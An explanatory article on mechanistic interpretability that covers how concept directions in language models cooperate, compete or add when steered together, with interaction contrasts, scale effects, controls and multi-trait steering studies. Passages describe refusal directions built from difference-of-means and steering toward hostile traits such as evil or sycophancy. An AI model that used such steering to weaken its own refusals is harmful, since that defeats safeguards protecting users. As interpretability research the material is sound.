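# How concepts inside neural networks compete, cooperate and combine

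## What are concept units, and what does it mean for two of them to compete or cooperate?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers examine and alter a neural network's internal parts to learn how it turns an input into an output. Much of their work concerns language models, which take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. Researchers can find parts of these models that are tied to particular concepts. For example, one part is active when the text is about Texas, and increasing the activity of another makes the model write about hair. A concept unit is any internal part tied to one concept in either of these ways, whatever its physical form.

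Most experiments change one concept unit and observe the effect. But ordinary text activates many units at once, and the effect of one may depend on which others are active. Research on interactions between concepts is about this dependence.

### The parts of a language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) at each token position, called the residual stream, and passes it up through a stack of layers. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes each layer as two additions, leaving out some rescaling steps. An attention block takes the vector as input and adds its output to it, then a feed-forward block does the same with the result. The vector at any depth is therefore the sum of the outputs of the earlier parts, so we can ask how much each part contributed.

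Attention heads, which make up the attention block, move information between positions. Some of a head's weights determine which earlier tokens it draws on, and the rest determine what information it moves from them. Neurons are in the feed-forward block and work on one position at a time. Each neuron responds to a particular pattern and adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how strongly it responds.

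Most neurons don't stand for a single concept. A LessWrong post, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, reports that GPT-4 could write short explanations that captured more than half the variation in activity for only 5,203 of the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model. That is under 2%. The post also mentions neurons in vision models that fire on both poetry and dice.

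The usual explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated in very small networks. A network can store more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles to each other. Each active concept then also produces a weak signal for several others, but the network can tolerate this noise as long as few concepts are active at the same time.

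Researchers often look for directions instead of neurons. The simplest method is to take a difference of means. They run the model on prompts that contain the concept and on prompts that don't, average the activation vectors in each group, and subtract one average from the other. Northeastern University's *Week 2*, a set of course notes on steering, pairs a request to explain how to bake cookies with an instruction to refuse to explain it. Over enough pairs like this, the difference points towards refusal. As *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) explains, everything other than the target concept has to average out to about the same in both groups. If the refusal prompts are also longer, the direction will reflect length as well as refusal. This matters for studying interactions because a direction that represents two concepts could be mistaken for one concept with many interactions.

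The other common source of directions is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that researchers train to rebuild activation vectors as sums of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. The dictionary might have 16,384 entries for vectors of 768 numbers. Each entry is called an SAE feature, and researchers name it after training by looking at the texts on which it is active. Which feature represents a concept depends partly on the dictionary used. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that repeated training runs produce dictionaries that only partly match, and that the matching share falls as the dictionaries grow.

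### Steering, ablation and circuits

Steering means adding a scaled concept direction to the model's activations while it runs. If x is the activation vector and d the direction, the model continues from x + αd, where α sets the strength and a negative α pushes away from the concept. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives an example using a "hair" feature in Google's Gemma-2 and the prompt "She saw". At low strength, the model wrote about a woman dressed in black, the same continuation it gave without steering. At a well-chosen strength, it wrote about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. When the strength was too high, it just repeated the word "hair".

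Ablation goes the other way: remove a unit's contribution, or replace it with a neutral value such as its average, and see what the model loses. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did something close to this in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using features from a relative of the SAE. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers Austin. When the researchers suppressed a group of "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became less active and the model named other state capitals. A group they had labelled "say a capital" hardly moved. (They drove the features to a negative multiple of their usual value, which is harsher than plain removal.)

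Researchers can use experiments like this to piece together a circuit, a subset of a network's parts and connections that is sufficient for a given task. In the Austin case, "Dallas" feeds "Texas", "capital" feeds "say a capital", and "Texas" and "say a capital" both feed "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that this picture is simplified and that it comes from a case where their tracing method worked. The method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

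### Cooperation, competition and redundancy

Two units cooperate when the activity of one raises the effect of the other. "Texas" and "say a capital" seem to do this. "Texas" by itself favours many words besides Austin, and "say a capital" favours dozens of cities, so they single out Austin only when combined. Consistent with this, suppressing the "say a capital" features made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

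This doesn't quite prove cooperation, however. If each unit added a fixed number of points to every word it promotes, Austin would still score highest because it is the only word that gets points from both. Cooperation in the strict sense requires "Texas" to add more to Austin's score when "say a capital" is active than when it is not.

Two units compete when they favour different outcomes and the activity of one lowers the activity or effect of the other. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default in chats and pushes the model towards an apology. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for familiar names and known answers inhibit that group, so the model answers basketball. This inhibition doesn't occur when the question is about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When Lindsey and colleagues turned up the "known answer" features on the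 Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport. They had to push well beyond the features' normal activity to get results of this kind, so the features they found are probably only part of the mechanism.

Two units are redundant when they supply the same effect, so the second adds little once the first has acted. The best-known evidence comes from experiments that remove parts of a model. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that after one attention layer was removed, another increased its effect and made up for part of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation for single attention heads across several model families, though a small but noticeable loss always remained.

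To illustrate the differences, suppose two units, A and B, are both off at first. The table gives invented numbers for how much the model's score for one answer changes when an experimenter switches them on. The last column is the interaction contrast, which is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects.

| Case | A alone | B alone | Both | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
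| Plain addition | +2 | +2 | +4 | 0 |
| Cooperation | +2 | +2 | +6 | +2 |
| Redundancy | +2 | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Competition | +2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The combined effect of A and B falls short of the sum by 2 under both redundancy and competition. Under redundancy, A and B push for the same answer, and the second unit has nothing left to contribute. Under competition, B favours another answer and cancels what A was doing. Because the shortfall is the same, we can tell the two cases apart only if we know what each unit does alone and which outcome it favours.

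Removal experiments make it even harder to tell redundancy from competition. When two redundant units are both on, switching off either one has no effect because the other compensates. Researchers have usually interpreted the Hydra effect this way, but competition can produce a similar result. Suppose a main unit adds 5 points to an answer and an opposing unit, which responds to the main unit, subtracts 2, for a total of 3. Removing the main unit also stops the opposing unit's subtraction, so the total drops to 0. Because the total falls by only 3 when a unit that supplied 5 is removed, a backup seems to have supplied the other 2.

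Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that such opposition explains self-repair. They had four language models judge statements true or false, found the one or two neurons per model that carried just over half of the verdict, and varied those neurons' signal by degrees instead of deleting it. In the untouched Gemma-2-9B, one later neuron took 2.1 points off the correct verdict. As the researchers weakened and then reversed the main signal, that neuron's contribution rose through zero to +3.9. Within the normal range of activity, such responses were nearly linear, which suggests that the opposition was there all along and isn't a reserve that switches on when the main signal is lost. The researchers offer this as the only explanation of self-repair, which is a broad claim to base on one true/false task and one circuit in GPT-2 Small. Still, the result is enough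 to make it unsafe to call a unit redundant just because removing it seems to have little effect.

### Occurring together, changing activity, changing effect

Words like "compete" are confusing partly because people use them to answer three separate questions: whether two concepts tend to occur together, whether one changes the other's activity, and whether one changes the other's effect on the output.

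How often two features occur together is a poor guide to how strongly they interact. In *PolySAE*, Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026) built a sparse autoencoder whose dictionary has extra terms for pairs of features, which contribute only when both features are active. One such pair was "star" and "coffee", in texts about Starbucks. In GPT-2 Small, the strength of a pair's extra term had a correlation of just 0.06 with how often the two features were active together, while the plain covariance of the features' activity had a correlation of 0.82, as one would expect. The extra terms concern how well the SAE rebuilds the activation vector, so they don't directly measure effects on the model's output.

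A negative correlation between two features doesn't show that they compete. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, calls two features rivals when their activity is negatively correlated across prompts, and interprets this as active competition. But a feature for cooking and a feature for tax law will be negatively correlated in most collections of text, even if neither suppresses the other. Harshavardhan also steered Gemma-2-2B along the difference between two rivals' directions. At the lowest strength, this changed the output on 20% of prompts on average, against 14% for a random direction. The modest gap suggests that these directions matter to the output, but two features with no influence on each other could have given the same result.

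Avoidance can also be an artifact of the measuring tool. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes how an SAE may include the direction for "starts with S" in its feature for the word "short". The "starts with S" feature then doesn't activate on that word, even though the network still represents both concepts.

One unit can change another's activity only if a path in the network leads from the first to the second. For example, "Dallas" comes before "Texas" in the circuit and activates it. Two SAE features at the same layer and position have no such path between them, so neither can change the other's activity there, except through any overlap between their directions. They can still alter each other's effects because later layers process them jointly, as Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) point out in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*.

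A change in a feature's activity may also have no effect on the output. Arad and colleagues gave each feature two scores, both running from about 0 to 1. The first measures how well the words that activate the feature match the words associated with it, and the second measures how much turning the feature up promotes those words. A feature for the word "primary" scored 0.82 on the first and nearly zero on the second, while the hair feature scored 0 and 0.81. Features rarely scored high on both. If A silences a feature like the one for "primary", the text may well stay the same.

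An experiment that steers only one concept leaves most of this open. Steering A and reading the output shows A's effect with B at whatever level the prompt gave it. Recording B during the run also shows whether A changes B on those prompts, but not whether B changes A, or whether any change in B contributed to the change in the output.

Testing two units one at a time can't show how their effects combine. In the first three rows of the table, A alone gives +2 and B alone gives +2, which fits a joint effect of 4, 6 or 2 equally well. Similarly, in the Austin example, the results of suppressing "Texas" and "say a capital" separately fit a plain sum as well as they fit cooperation. Telling these apart requires suppressing both in the same run and comparing Austin's score across all four conditions: neither suppressed, only "Texas", only "say a capital", and both.

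## How is the interaction between two concepts measured?

Researchers usually measure an interaction by running the same prompts under four conditions, as in the Austin example: neither concept changed, only A changed, only B changed, and both changed. In *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions*, Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues (2026) trace this design, called a factorial experiment, to agricultural research and to the statisticians Ronald Fisher and Frank Yates, who named it in their 1935 writings. Information theory has a separate notion of synergy, which researchers compute from ordinary activity without changing anything.

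### The interaction contrast

Let Y be the outcome, such as the model's score for one answer. In symbols, the interaction contrast is

I = Y(AB) − Y(A) − Y(B) + Y(0)

where Y(0) is the outcome with neither concept changed. Rearranging the terms gives [Y(AB) − Y(B)] − [Y(A) − Y(0)], which is the effect of A when B is also changed, minus the effect of A by itself. Exchanging A and B gives the same number, so the contrast can't show which concept acts on the other. Yates defined the interaction as half this quantity, so two papers could report figures for the same data that differ by a factor of two.

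The interaction contrast is noisier than the individual effects it is built from because it combines four averages instead of two. With independent samples, its standard error is about 1.4 times as large, so it needs twice as many samples per average to reach the same precision.

A positive I means that Y was higher with both changes than the separate effects predict. Whether that is better or worse depends on what Y measures. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, varied three parts of a prompt (output format, persona and urgency) and measured the share of 164 programming problems that the model solved. With GPT-4o-mini, the effect of one combination was 12.2 percentage points below the sum of the separate effects, so the negative I meant more damage than expected. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, replaced the activations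 at several layers with SAE reconstructions and measured cross-entropy, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting text. For standard SAEs, I was also strongly negative, but because higher cross-entropy is worse, this meant less damage than expected.

Whether a pair is subadditive or superadditive also depends on the starting point. In the redundancy row of the earlier table, switching on A and B together gives +2 rather than the +4 expected from adding their separate effects, so the pair is subadditive. If both are already on, switching off either one loses nothing, but switching off both loses 2, which is more than the separate losses combined, so the pair is superadditive. The contrast is −2 in both cases.

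The sign of an interaction also doesn't identify its mechanism. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, call the term "interaction" somewhat unfortunate, because in statistics it means only that effects aren't additive. It doesn't imply that one factor reinforces or blocks the other in the body or, in this case, the network.

### How the scale can reverse the result

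A language model gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. When only two answers are considered, the probability of the first is p = 1/(1 + e^−x), where x is its logit minus the second answer's logit. For simplicity, we call x the logit of the answer.

Suppose steering A adds 3 to the logit, steering B adds 3, and steering both adds 6. The effects are exactly additive in logits, so I is zero. The table shows the same experiment in probabilities for three prompts with different starting points.

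| Starting logit | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both | I in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.881 | +0.36 |
| −3 | 0.047 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.953 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.998 | −0.41 |

A and B did the same thing on all three prompts, but a researcher who looked only at probabilities would report cooperation on the first, independence on the second, and redundancy or competition on the third.

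The curve that turns logits into probabilities is flat at both ends and steepest in the middle. If two concepts each add 3 to a starting logit of −4, the first 3 points raise the probability less than the next 3, which cross the steep part of the curve, so the second concept seems to achieve more than the first. From a starting logit of 0, either concept alone brings the probability close to 1. Adding their separate effects predicts a probability of 1.41, which is impossible, so the joint effect has to be smaller than the sum. The lower limit of 0 has the same effect on suppression. If A and B each subtract 3 from a starting logit of 0, their separate drops in probability add up to 0.91, but the probability can fall by at most 0.5.

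*Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026), a statistics paper about models of changing networks, calls this kind of interaction "mechanical" because it comes only from the shape of the curve.

Some evidence suggests that logits are the more natural scale for steering. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say various statements typical of a persona, such as a narcissist. They steered the model towards the persona and also put up to 128 example answers in the prompt. A formula in which steering and examples add in log-odds (the logit of the probability) predicted the model's answers at steering strengths left out of the fitting, with a correlation of 0.98. In probabilities, the same additive process produced long flat stretches and then a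 sudden switch in behaviour. But steering and examples both pushed the same concept, and the effects of two different concepts may not add as neatly.

Some interactions remain however the outcome is rescaled. Berrington de González and Cox call an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects additive. Their example is lung cancer. Compared with people who had neither exposure, the risk was 21.7 times as high with smoking alone, 10.2 times with asbestos alone, and 43.1 times with both. Adding the excess risks predicts 30.9 for both exposures, and multiplying the risks predicts 221. The observed 43.1 is far below the multiplicative prediction and above the additive one, though the difference from the additive one is not statistically significant. If A raises the outcome without B but lowers it with B, the interaction is not removable, because no transformation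 that preserves order can make the two effects additive.

In the earlier table of invented numbers, the interaction in the cooperation row (+2, +2, +6) is removable. The interaction in the competition row (+2, 0, 0) isn't, because A has an effect without B and none with it, and that stays true on every scale. The redundancy row's interaction (+2, +2, +2) isn't removable either, though it may appear only because the measure hit its maximum. Scores can easily reach the maximum when another language model grades the text from 0 to 100. Once several conditions score close to 100, no transformation can recover the differences between them.

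### Other choices that change the result

Even on a fixed scale, I depends on how strongly the researcher steers. If the strengths α and β are small and the outcome changes smoothly, I is roughly proportional to αβ. Halving both strengths then halves each separate effect but cuts the interaction to a quarter, so weak steering tends to look additive. Ma and colleagues saw something like this when they removed SAE features from three models. In eight of nine settings, separate effects left a smaller share of the variation unexplained when half of each feature's contribution was removed instead of all of it.

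At high strengths, a feature's effect can reverse. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) steered Qwen3-1.7B with a feature that was most active on disclaimers such as "I don't have personal thoughts". Without steering, 87.5% of replies to questions about the model's nature contained a disclaimer. Turning the feature up lowered the share to 34.4% and then to 0%, and turning it far down lowered it to 3.1%. For such a feature, a contrast measured at one strength is a poor guide to the contrast at another.

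The interaction between two concepts also depends on which other concepts are active. In the logit example, the three starting points could be the same prompt with different additional concepts active. Ma and colleagues therefore define the interaction of two features relative to a background, meaning the set of other features left switched on, and then average over many backgrounds. This average can hide interactions that vary in sign, since a pair with a contrast of +1 on half the backgrounds and −1 on the other half averages to zero.

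A third choice is which behaviour to score. Steering towards one trait can also shift another. In *PERSONA* (2026), steering a model to be nervous also made it more careless, with carelessness rising about 18% as much as nervousness. Two-trait experiments therefore need scores for both traits in all four conditions. Fluency and task accuracy would each give a further contrast, possibly with a different sign. For example, the effects of two concepts might add exactly when scored by how strongly the text expresses them, while steering both together makes the model much worse at arithmetic.

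Scoring rules often use fewer than four cells. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) steered every pair among 19 traits and had a language model grade how strongly the text expressed each trait. They called a pair constructive if both traits scored at least 50 out of 100 and neither fell more than 20 points below its score when steered alone. This is a sensible test of whether two traits can coexist, but it doesn't measure an interaction contrast, because two traits with no influence on each other can still count as constructive.

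Finally, "A changed" can mean that a researcher added concept A, removed it, or swapped it for another. Steering to add a concept often pushes a unit well past its normal range, which removal never does. Adding and removing would test the same four combinations of A and B only if each unit were simply on or off. When Ma and colleagues removed features and measured logits, the separate effects typically left between 1.5% and 8% of the variation unexplained. When they instead added 16 steering directions to Llama-3.1-8B and measured accuracy on exam questions, the separate effects left 64% unexplained. Both the intervention and the outcome differed, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the increase.

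Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, put hints about a user's race, gender or age into conversations and asked five models for film recommendations. Two kinds of hint together shifted the recommendations, relative to neutral conversations, by 28% to 38% less than the sum of their separate shifts. The researchers also swapped one hint and tested whether the effect depended on the other hint in the conversation. In Llama-3-8B, changing the race hints from White to Black raised the share of race-stereotyped films by 0.26 for a female user and 0.10 for a male user. But such dependence was rare, and only 12 of these contrasts across the models remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

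The two results are compatible because they come from different measures. The first uses the distance between two sets of film descriptions, which can't be negative and counts any change in the set. If almost any change of wording would alter the set somewhat, adding the distances for two single hints counts that effect twice, so the distance for both hints together is bound to fall somewhat short of the sum.

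### Controls

Each concept must have the same strength alone as in the joint condition. Otherwise, subtracting the separate effects from the joint effect leaves a remainder that looks like an interaction. Yan and colleagues put two race hints and two gender hints in each mixed conversation. Their single-concept conversations had two hints of one kind and neutral remarks in the other two turns. Four hints of one kind would have been twice the dose that concept had in the mixed conversations.

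Even at equal strengths, two pushes together disturb the model more than one. If their directions are at right angles, the combined push is 1.41 times as long as either. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen strengthened three related features at once, philosophical vocabulary appeared in 89% of replies to everyday requests such as a soup recipe. One of those features alone, at the same strength, produced it in none. But at double strength, which roughly matched the size of the combined push, that feature produced it in 56%, so the size of the push accounted for much of the apparent joint effect.

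Random directions of matched size help separate the effect of what a concept represents from the effect of disturbing the activations. Suppressing one set of three features together made Qwen3-1.7B write recipes and instructions with meaningless codes in place of content in 7 of 72 replies. Random directions that disturbed the activations equally did this in 6 of 2,400 replies, and five other sets of three features, matched for size, did it in 0 of 360. Seven replies isn't many, and four came from one recipe prompt, but size alone doesn't easily explain the gap. The random directions also cut the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third, so the researchers compared the kind of damage instead of treating the random runs as undamaged text. A useful control when testing two concepts, A and B, is to keep A and replace B with a random direction of the same length. If the measured interaction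 stays the same, it didn't depend on what B represents. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their study lacks random controls.

Steered text needs a coherence check because broken text can be mistaken for competition. If steering both concepts reduces the output to repetition, the scores for both will probably drop. A common safeguard is to require a minimum coherence score. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) kept only layers where a language model rated the steered text at least 50 out of 100 for coherence. But that study set the threshold while steering one trait at a time, so a joint run needs its own check. Simple detectors also miss a lot of broken text. With the disclaimer feature turned up to its middle setting, a standard detector of loops and very short replies flagged none of the 96 outputs. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that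 only 12 of them were free of repeated phrases and had a normal variety of words, compared with 89 of 96 without steering.

The final measurement should use prompts that played no part in building or tuning the interventions. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) used 45 prompts to build its steering directions, 32 to choose the layer and strength, and another 128 to evaluate them. If the same prompts were used for tuning and evaluation, a researcher might pick the settings at which A and B each happened to work best on those prompts. Part of that success would be luck that the joint condition wouldn't share, so the separate effects would be overestimated and the pair would look subadditive.

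### The number of combinations

With n concepts there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples. The 19 traits that Zeng and colleagues studied form 171 pairs and 969 triples. The pairs can share their baseline and single-trait runs, so testing all of them at one strength takes 191 conditions. Including the triples raises the total to 1,160.

Varying the strength makes these measurements compute-intensive. Zeng and colleagues tested five strengths for each trait alone but only the highest for pairs, all at one layer. Testing every combination of the five strengths would have required 25 conditions per pair, or 4,275 in total. In Qwen3-8B, their sweep of 30 settings for a single trait took 9.6 hours on one GPU. At that rate, the pairs would take about two months and the triples more than four years. Researchers who want to go further have to test a sample of combinations and fit a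 model to the results, as Ma and colleagues did with 16 features, which have 65,536 possible combinations.

Testing many pairs also produces false alarms. With 171 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, eight or nine pairs on average would appear to interact even if none did.

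## What happens when two concepts are steered at the same time?

Steering two concepts at once can produce both at close to full strength, only one of them, or neither. In the broadest count, Zeng and colleagues steered 171 pairs of traits in Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. Both traits stayed close to full strength in 64 pairs, one trait dominated in 67, and both lost much of their strength in 40.

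### All 171 pairs of 19 traits

The traits include hostile ones such as evil and angry, styles such as sarcastic and loquacious, and the Big Five from personality psychology (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The researchers computed each trait's vector as the difference of means between replies written under an instruction to show the trait and those written under an instruction to avoid it. To steer a pair, they added both vectors at layer 20, each multiplied by 2.5, the highest strength they tested. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did the grading.

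A pair is constructive if both traits score at least 50 out of 100 and neither drops more than 20 points below its score when steered alone. It is dominant if one trait scores at least 50 and the other drops by more than 20 points, and destructive if both drop by more than 20 points.

Zeng and colleagues also classified each trait by its score without steering and how much steering raised that score. A natural trait has an average score of at least 70 without steering and gains no more than 10 points at full strength. A steerable trait starts below 70 and gains at least 10 points, and its score rises with steering strength at one or more layers. In Qwen3-8B, three of the 19 traits were natural and the other 16 were steerable.

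| Pair | Number | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive | Mean sum of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 171.5 |
| One natural, one steerable | 48 | 26 | 22 | 0 | 118.9 |
| Two steerable traits | 120 | 35 | 45 | 40 | 71.0 |

All 40 destructive pairs consist of two steerable traits. The researchers conclude that a natural trait acts as an anchor. In the mixed pairs that went wrong, the natural trait held up and its steerable partner fell.

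Part of this pattern follows from the definitions. Suppose a natural trait scores 85 without steering and 90 with it. If the second vector completely cancels the first, the trait falls back to 85, which does not count as a loss. It counts as lost only below 70, so the second vector would have to suppress something the model does anyway. A steerable trait that rises from 10 to 80 counts as lost once it falls below 60, even if it keeps about 70% of its gain. The vector of a natural trait also points towards the model's usual behaviour, so steering a mixed pair is probably closer to steering one trait than two.

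The definitions don't guarantee the result, since a hostile trait could have pushed a default like agreeableness well below its usual level while also losing strength itself. That didn't happen in any of the 51 pairs. But every pair includes at least one of the same three natural traits, so the pairs are much weaker evidence than 51 independent tests.

The class definitions also overlap in some cases and leave others uncovered. If two traits each drop from 90 to 60, the pair meets the rules for both dominant and destructive. If neither trait drops much but one scores below 50, the pair fits no class. Every pair received exactly one label, so the researchers must have settled such cases some other way.

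A slightly stricter rule might leave far fewer than 64 constructive pairs. A pair needs a combined score of at least 100 to count as constructive, and the 64 average 106. The three pairs of natural traits among them average 171.5, so the other 61 must average about 103. Either nearly all of those 61 are within a few points of the cutoff, or some don't meet the rule as written. The researchers varied the cutoffs for the trait labels and found that moving the one for unsteered scores between 65 and 75 changed nothing, but they don't describe a similar check for the pair classes.

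The comparison score could also exaggerate the losses. It is the trait's maximum score when steered alone. If that means its best result at any layer, a trait that works best at layer 25 would show a loss in the pair test even if its partner had no effect. Layer 20 was the most common best layer, so this would affect only some traits.

Steering strength may also matter. Evil with sarcastic and angry with evil were both destructive pairs, even though the traits seem compatible. Their vectors may have pushed too hard in a similar direction. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. It averaged 0.24 for destructive pairs, 0.13 for constructive ones and −0.02 for dominant ones. When two vectors of equal length are added, the result is 1.57 times as long as either at a cosine of 0.24, 1.50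 times at 0.13 and 1.40 times at −0.02.

The destructive pairs tended to get the largest push, with each vector already at its maximum. If that push broke the text, the pair would count as destructive, because the rules don't require the text to be coherent. The difference between 1.57 and 1.50 is too small to explain all the destructive pairs, but how much it does explain can't be determined from a study at a single strength. Repeating the 40 destructive pairs at half strength would help, because if most of them recovered, their traits were not incompatible.

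### A pair that nearly adds

*PERSONA* reports a much more orderly result in Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size from the same family. Steering the model to be inventive and nervous at once produced each trait almost as strongly as steering for that trait alone.

| Trait scored | Unsteered | Steered alone | Steered together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventive | 63.3 | 88.4 | 87.9 |
| Nervous | 13.0 | 45.6 | 44.8 |

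Both traits kept about 98% of their gain. An interaction contrast requires four conditions, and each row has only three. The inventive row is missing the score for inventiveness when only nervousness is steered. If we call that score u, the contrast is 87.9 − 88.4 − u + 63.3, or 62.8 − u. If steering nervousness alone leaves inventiveness at 63.3, the contrast is −0.5, and the corresponding assumption gives −0.8 for the nervous row. But if steering nervousness alone cut inventiveness to 55, the contrast would be +7.8, and the two vectors would be interacting even though the joint score barely differs from the score for steering inventiveness alone.

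This pair fits none of the audit's classes. It is neither dominant nor destructive because neither trait drops by more than 20 points, and it isn't constructive because nervousness scores below 50. Nervousness reached only 45.6 when steered alone, so it falls short because the steering was weak, not because of the other trait.

Differences in strength probably account for part of the gap between the two studies. Both added their vectors at layer 20, but the single scores in *PERSONA* come from a strength of 1, where nervousness was still well below the 96.8 it reached at a strength of 2. If interactions grow with the product of the two strengths, raising each from 1 to 2.5 makes them 6.25 times as large. Contrasts of −0.5 and −0.8 would become about −3 and −5, still far from the 20-point drop that counts as a loss in the audit. However, that rule holds only at low strengths, and a strength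 of 2.5 may disturb one model more than another.

The choice of pair matters at least as much. The audit covers every combination of traits, including many that few people would want, and 35 of its 120 pairs of steerable traits were constructive. So the audit is consistent with inventive and nervous combining well.

*PERSONA* also tested vector arithmetic with a 44-item personality questionnaire, rewritten as scenarios for the model to respond to. Adding the outgoing and compassionate vectors raised both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting the compassionate vector from the outgoing one kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness. These tests check only whether each score moves in the expected direction, so a joint effect half the size of the sum of the separate effects would still pass.

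The first test, which combined outgoing with compassionate, was also easy. The model scored 90.8 for compassion without steering and 95.9 with it, so compassion is a natural trait in the audit's terms. In the audit, mixed pairs of this kind never turned destructive. Another test, outgoing minus solitary, hardly involves two concepts. The vectors for opposite traits point in roughly opposite directions, so subtracting one is much like adding more of the other.

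In another experiment, the model chose a mixture of trait vectors to suit each turn of a conversation. A judge preferred the steered replies to unsteered ones in 73% to 91% of comparisons, depending on the model. This suggests that mixtures can be useful, but a comparison with no steering doesn't show whether the vectors' effects added together.

### One merged vector or several layers

Some attempts at adding vectors have gone less well. In an early test in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) tried to steer Llama 2 7B Chat on five behaviours at once: myopia, wealth-seeking, agreeableness, political sycophancy and opposition to immigration. They used questions with two possible answers and counted how often the model gave the one that matched the behaviour. One myopia question offered an 8% chance of $100 today or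 a 12% chance of $200 in a month.

The first experiment merged the five behaviours' vectors into one and applied it at layer 15. It tested eight versions: the mean or the sum of the vectors, with or without weighting each by the strength that had worked best for its behaviour, and either added or subtracted. Only myopia shifted substantially in the intended direction. Wealth-seeking had responded well to its own vector but did not shift substantially in any version. The answers on immigration generally moved in the wrong direction. With some versions, the model gave the same option almost every time, whatever the question.

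Some of this failure may come from the strength of the steering rather than from conflict between the behaviours. The mean of five vectors contains each at a fifth of its strength, so we would expect weak effects from the half of the versions that use the mean. The sum keeps each at full strength, but if the five vectors are equally long and at right angles to one another, it is about 2.2 times as long as any of them, which could well be enough to break the model's ability to answer.

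The researchers then added each vector at its own layer, from myopia at layer 11 to opposition to immigration at layer 15. Myopia and wealth-seeking now responded about as strongly as they had alone. The other behaviours did less well:

- Agreeableness had a weaker and less stable effect, and moved the wrong way at low strengths.
- Opposition to immigration responded only at low strengths.
- Sycophancy didn't respond, but it hadn't responded to its own vector either.

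The cost to the model's general ability to predict text was a couple of percentage points at a strength of 1.

This was an improvement, but separate layers may not be the reason. The researchers tried 81 strengths for the separate vectors and only eight versions of the merged one, so the separate vectors had more chances to succeed. Using separate layers also doesn't keep the concepts apart. A vector added at layer 11 stays in the residual stream, so by layer 15 the stream contains all five vectors, along with whatever the layers in between have computed from the earlier ones. Van der Weij and colleagues had expected this to cause its own interactions.

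A plain sum of vectors at one layer worked in *PERSONA*, which also suggests that separate layers aren't always necessary. But using separate layers lets each concept's vector be added where it works best.

Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, used Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 14 and 32 billion. In one experiment, they steered for a reply that was both short and in another language. The language vector is the difference between the model's mean activations on English text and on text in the target language. The conciseness vector comes from prompts with and without a request such as "Be concise". Language steering worked best at the earliest of the four layers they tried and conciseness steering generally at the second, so they added each vector there.

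They judged the replies to 70 English prompts on whether a classifier recognised the target language, how much shorter the reply was, and whether it was still a relevant and coherent answer. They combined the three scores with a harmonic mean, which falls sharply if any one is low. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, for example, have an ordinary average of 0.7 but a harmonic mean of 0.54.

On average across the target languages, co-steering generally did worse than prompting for a brief answer in the target language. Results varied widely between languages in all four models. Qwen2.5-14B did best and Llama-3.1-8B worst.

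Even responses presented as successes could be flawed. When asked how vaccination protects people and what herd immunity is, Llama-3.1-8B replied in German that vaccines protect against infections, and that no infection means no illness and no pain. The researchers present this reply as a successful example because it is short and in German, but it contains grammatical errors and leaves out herd immunity.

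Comparing co-steering with prompting shows which method is more useful, but not whether the two concepts interact. Language is a convenient concept for testing interaction because a model given an English prompt should almost always reply in English if it is unsteered or steered only toward conciseness. Two of the four conditions therefore have a German score close to zero, so the interaction contrast is the share of German replies with both vectors minus the share with the language vector alone.

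Kang and colleagues suggest that vectors combine well when they are nearly at right angles to each other. The vectors for language and conciseness overlap slightly at later layers, whereas those for language and refusal are closer to right angles and combined more reliably. They also found that languages for which a combination did badly tended to have vectors with cosines further from zero.

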